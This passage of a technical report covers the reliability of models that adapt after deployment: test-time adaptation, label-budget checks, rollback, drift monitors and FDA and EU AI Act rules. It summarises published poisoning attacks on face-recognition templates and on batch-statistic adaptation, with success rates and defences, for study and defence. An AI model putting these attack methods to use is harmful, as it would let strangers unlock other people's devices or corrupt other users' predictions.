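Frequent corrections may also make a model less steady. In a test on nine years of loans, Rahman and Tabassum found that recalibrating every year cut the average gap between predicted and actual default rates from 3.5 points to 2.6, but the average year-to-year change in the model's quality rose from 0.032 to 0.042. This evidence is weak because, with only nine years of data, the uncertainty ranges overlap. Such unsteadiness would matter to a lender who has set a cut-off using last year's scores.

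### Data that someone has chosen to do harm

An attacker can corrupt a model that updates on the device by feeding it chosen inputs. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) studied face recognition systems that, like Face ID, add new captures to the owner's stored face. The attacker has one photograph of the owner and access to the camera, and presents a series of images that shift the stored data until the system accepts both people. The owner can still log in and so has no reason to suspect an attack. The attack worked in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts when the attacker knew the recognition network, and in about 15% when the attacker did not. The tests used research systems, not Face ID, whose added captures expire after a limited number of matches.

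Their defence relies on malicious updates all pushing the stored data in one direction, which ordinary changes in lighting or glasses mostly do not. The detector caught over 99% of attacks after two malicious updates. When it was set to miss malicious updates as often as it rejected honest ones, both error rates were 7 to 14% (the equal error rate). At that setting, a phone would discard up to one in seven of the updates that keep it current with its owner.

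Test-time adaptation has a different weakness when the model recomputes its normalisation statistics from a batch, because every image in the batch then affects the predictions for all the others. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, showed that an attacker who controlled 10 of the 200 images in a batch could make the model give a chosen wrong answer for someone else's unaltered image. On ImageNet-C, this worked in at least 92.8% of trials with each of the six adaptation methods they tested. With 20 malicious images, Tent's error rate on everyone else's images rose from 45% to 75%. Fixed models avoid this weakness, as does LeanTTA, which treats each image separately.

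The attacker in those tests knew the model's current parameters and had access to the other users' images. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, removed both advantages and left the attacker with the original model only. These are error rates on CIFAR-10-C, where the unadapted model was wrong on 43.8% of images:

| Method | No attack | Worst of seven attacks |
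|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% |

Under attack, Tent performed far worse than no adaptation and EATA slightly worse, while ROID and CoTTA kept nearly all their benefit. In both ROID and CoTTA, predictions or updates depend on a slowly moving average of past parameters, which no single batch can change much.

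Su and colleagues then added defences one at a time to plain entropy minimisation. Under the attack that raised its error to 73.9%, learning only from very confident predictions cut the error to 35.9%. Requiring the model's predictions to match across altered copies of each image lowered it to 20.1%, and a slow-moving average lowered it to 19.8%, about the same as Tent with no attack. Each altered copy takes another pass through the network, which adds computing time, and a device that skips uncertain images has fewer to learn from.

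Wu and colleagues tested a defence that gives the training statistics 60% of the weight and uses only training statistics in the last few layers. It cut the attack's success rate by about 50 percentage points with a negligible loss of accuracy on corrupted images, but a larger number of malicious images could still overcome it. *MedBN* (2024) replaces the batch average with the median, so one extreme image has little effect. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the average is 22 and the median is 3.

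Newer work studies harder settings, but the problem remains unsolved. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes attacks on groups of devices that adapt to their users and share what they learn, and *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a defence that developers can add to existing methods. Some devices are much more exposed than others. A phone or a shared server regularly receives input from strangers, while an attacker would have to be physically present to affect what a forest camera records.

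### How many labelled examples a check needs

The most direct check is a small labelled set that the device keeps and never trains on. After each update, it scores the new model on the set and rejects the update if accuracy has fallen. How small the set can be depends on the drop that matters. If accuracy was p₀ and has fallen to p₁, the number of examples needed is about

n = [(1.64·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

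The 1.64 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real drop. For a fall from 80% to 75%, the two terms in the numerator are 0.656 and 0.364. Dividing their sum, 1.02, by the 0.05 drop and squaring the result gives a sample size of about 420.

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Labelled examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 30 |
| 80% | 75% | 420 |
| 90% | 85% | 250 |
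| 90% | 89% | 5,700 |

Storage isn't a problem if the feature extractor is frozen, since the features of 420 images take about 2 MB. Labels are harder to get, especially for rare species. At the average StreamTrap camera, the two rarest species have about 49 images between them, enough to detect only a drop of about 20 points in either. A test set that the developer loaded before installation can reveal forgetting, but it contains no current images of the site, so it can't show whether the update helped there.

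Comparing the new model with the old one on the same images takes far fewer labels. Where the two models agree, they are both right or both wrong, so a label would not change the comparison. Suppose an update introduces errors on 7% of images and corrects errors on 2%, so that accuracy falls by five points. About 220 random images are enough to detect this drop, and a person needs to label only the 9% on which the models disagree, or about 20 images. The same comparison works with any frozen model, including the one installed at the factory, but it can't reveal that both models have got worse.

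Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a controller, PORTAL, on this property in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* For each batch, it freezes the predictions of the unchanged model and of one or more adapted versions, collects a few labels where those predictions differ, and uses the version that does best. It stops collecting labels when the remaining ones could not change the choice.

One test presented the PACS images one class at a time. An adaptation method that did well on mixed images fell to 22.6% accuracy, while the unchanged model scored 50.9% and PORTAL scored 51.3%. Counting only the batches that adaptation made worse, accuracy dropped 32.4 points without selection and 0.3 points with it. The labels prevented nearly all the harm but added little beyond that in this stream.

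An earlier version of the test used the adapted predictions only if they had fewer errors than the unchanged model's on three labelled images, chosen where the two models differed most. Over 816 batches, always adapting lost 5.8 points, while this rule gained 2.3, or 1.8 when the labelled images were excluded from the score. When the three images were chosen at random, the gain was 0.9. On ImageNet-C, where adaptation reliably helped, the rule gained 0.6 points and always adapting gained 1.4.

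At three labels a batch, that test uses about 2,400 labels, more than most ecologists would supply for one camera. The labelled images must also be representative. Zhang and colleagues show that if the labelled images favour the worse model strongly enough, each extra label makes the wrong choice more certain. This could happen if someone labels only the clear daytime pictures.

Repeating a check also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, a device that tests itself after every update has about an even chance of at least one false alarm within 14 updates.

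### Limits, rollback and staged release

The device can protect existing predictions without labels by limiting how far each update moves the parameters, as Persona does by capping every change. If the feature extractor is frozen and each class score is the product of a weight vector and the features z, then moving each weight vector by at most r changes each score by at most r times the length of z. For example, if r is 0.1 and the length is 10, each score can change by at most 1, so a prediction that leads the runner-up by more than 2 can't flip. Before accepting an update, the device could count how many of its stored examples have such a lead. However, a tight limit also prevents the update from correcting confident mistakes, and the guarantee no longer holds once an update changes the extractor.

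To roll back an update, the device must have kept an earlier version of the model. This takes little storage if only a small part of the model changes. For example, a final layer for 1,280 features and ten species takes about 51 KB. Restoring the parameters isn't always enough, because the examples that caused the damage may still be in the buffer, and the next update would learn from them again. The device should therefore also remove the examples it has stored since the earlier version. Rollback also doesn't correct the labels that the bad model has already attached to photographs.

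A device can avoid some of these mistakes by running the new model alongside the old one for a while before relying on the new one. If the two models share a frozen extractor, the device only has to compute one extra final layer per image.

Companies that update models from a server usually release them in stages, for instance to 1% of devices, then 10%, then all of them. This doesn't carry over directly to on-device updating, because each device makes its own model, and testing the models on the first hundred devices doesn't test the one the next device will make. A developer can instead release the update procedure in stages (the learning rate, the buffer rule, the trigger and the limits). If the procedure causes no serious harm on 100 trial devices, the developer can be 95% confident that it seriously harms fewer than 3% of similar devices, which could still be nearly 300 in a fleet of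 10,000. The trial devices also need labels so that the developer can detect harm.

### Monitors for a model that keeps changing

Statisticians have designed monitors that can check a model after every input without accumulating false alarms. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) describes one based on betting. Before release, the developer records how the entropy of the model's predictions is distributed on ordinary unlabelled data. After release, the monitor converts the entropy of each new prediction into its rank u in that distribution, from 0 for the most certain to 1 for the least. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

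The monitor starts with one unit of play money and multiplies it after each image by

1 + ε·(u − 0.5),

where ε is the size and direction of the bet, between −2 and 2, and the monitor must choose it before it has u. If nothing has changed, the game is fair and the money has no tendency to grow. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of its ever reaching 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. An alarm at 100 therefore has a false-alarm rate of 1% over the device's whole life.

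If conditions change so that every image has a rank of 0.7, and ε is 1, the money grows by 20% per image and passes 100 at the 26th. An alarm would usually take longer, because real ranks vary and the monitor has to learn a good ε. Bar and colleagues do not give a typical delay, but in a long test on ImageNet photographs with the mildest change in brightness, the money reached about 10²⁰⁰. Their method also uses the bets to control adaptation, so the model hardly changes when ε stays near zero. On undisturbed ImageNet images, its parameters moved less from their original values than with the other methods they compared.

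Camera footage can easily violate the guarantee's conditions. In a burst of ten hard frames with ranks of 0.95, the first frame predicts the other nine, so the game is no longer fair. With ε at 1, that burst would multiply the money by 41. The monitor also responds to changes in entropy, which may be unrelated to accuracy. Bar and colleagues acknowledge that a change in class frequencies alone could set it off. A passing herd might cause such a change.

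Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, monitor the error rate itself. Their alarm goes off when a cautious lower estimate of the model's average error since deployment exceeds its original error by more than a set tolerance, five points in most tests. The estimate comes from a confidence sequence, a range that remains valid no matter how often it is checked. If labels are available, the method needs no assumption about the kind of shift.

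Without labels, they substitute the model's own uncertainty. They choose a confidence threshold on 1,000 labelled examples from the original conditions and then use the bound

error now ≥ (share uncertain now) − (share originally uncertain but right).

Suppose 8% of the original predictions were uncertain but correct. If 40% of predictions are uncertain today, the error rate is at least 32%. This assumes that the share of uncertain but correct predictions has grown by no more than today's share of confident mistakes. Light fog that makes a model hesitate over animals it still identifies correctly would break the assumption and could cause a false alarm. An aged sensor that makes a model confidently wrong satisfies the assumption, but the bound stays low and no alarm is raised. The method limits the chance of a false alarm, to 20% over the whole run in the tests, but doesn't guarantee that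 it will detect failures. The impossibility results show that no label-free method can guarantee detecting all of them.

The monitor worked well where uncertainty and error rose together. On ImageNet images with heavy noise, it raised an alarm within 25 batches for every adaptation method. It raised no alarm on unaltered images or on satellite images whose error rose by less than the tolerance. It also detected a model that had collapsed to a single answer. It failed under severe shift for methods that adapt only the final layer, the least demanding kind of on-device update. Replacing uncertainty with the distance to the nearest class average fixed this.

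The quick alarms came when the shift was present from the start. Because the monitor tracks the average error since deployment, it takes longer to detect a late failure. If a model has 10% error for 1,000 batches and then 30%, its average doesn't pass 15% until 334 batches later, even without an allowance for statistical noise. The device must also keep the 1,000 labelled examples and run the model on all of them again whenever it resets the threshold.

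Two other monitors address the same problem. Under stated assumptions, the one in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) provably detects harmful shifts and limits false alarms on harmless ones. The one in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests whether the average error has risen too far and limits false alarms.

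### Rules for products that change after approval

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review a significant change before selling the changed device. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without a new application. Under the agency's guidance for AI, finalized in December 2024, a plan describes the changes, explains how the maker will train, test and release each one, and assesses their risks and benefits. A plan can include automatic changes and changes that differ from one device to another, so it can cover a wearable that adapts to its wearer.

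On-device updating makes the testing in this scheme harder. Suppose a plan for a heart monitor says that the share of dangerous rhythms it detects may not fall from 90% to 89%. By the formula above, checking this takes about 5,700 recordings of dangerous rhythms. A company can keep that many to test one central model. A watch that updates its own model would have to store them and test every new version on them, and the recordings would come from other people, not the wearer.

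The European Union's AI Act has similar provisions for high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment and credit scoring and many safety-critical products. The category excludes wildlife cameras and software that only confirms a phone owner's identity. The main duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

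Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the Act's requirements. For systems that keep learning, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider fixed them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The provider of a model that learns on the device can fix the update procedure in advance, but not the resulting performance, which depends on data the device hasn't collected yet. The provider could instead promise a minimum performance, and would then need a check on each device to enforce it.

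Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and security, requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take measures against poisoned training data where appropriate. Pseudo-labels clearly carry the first risk. Labels from outside the model, such as a passcode or a weather station's reading, carry much less of it.
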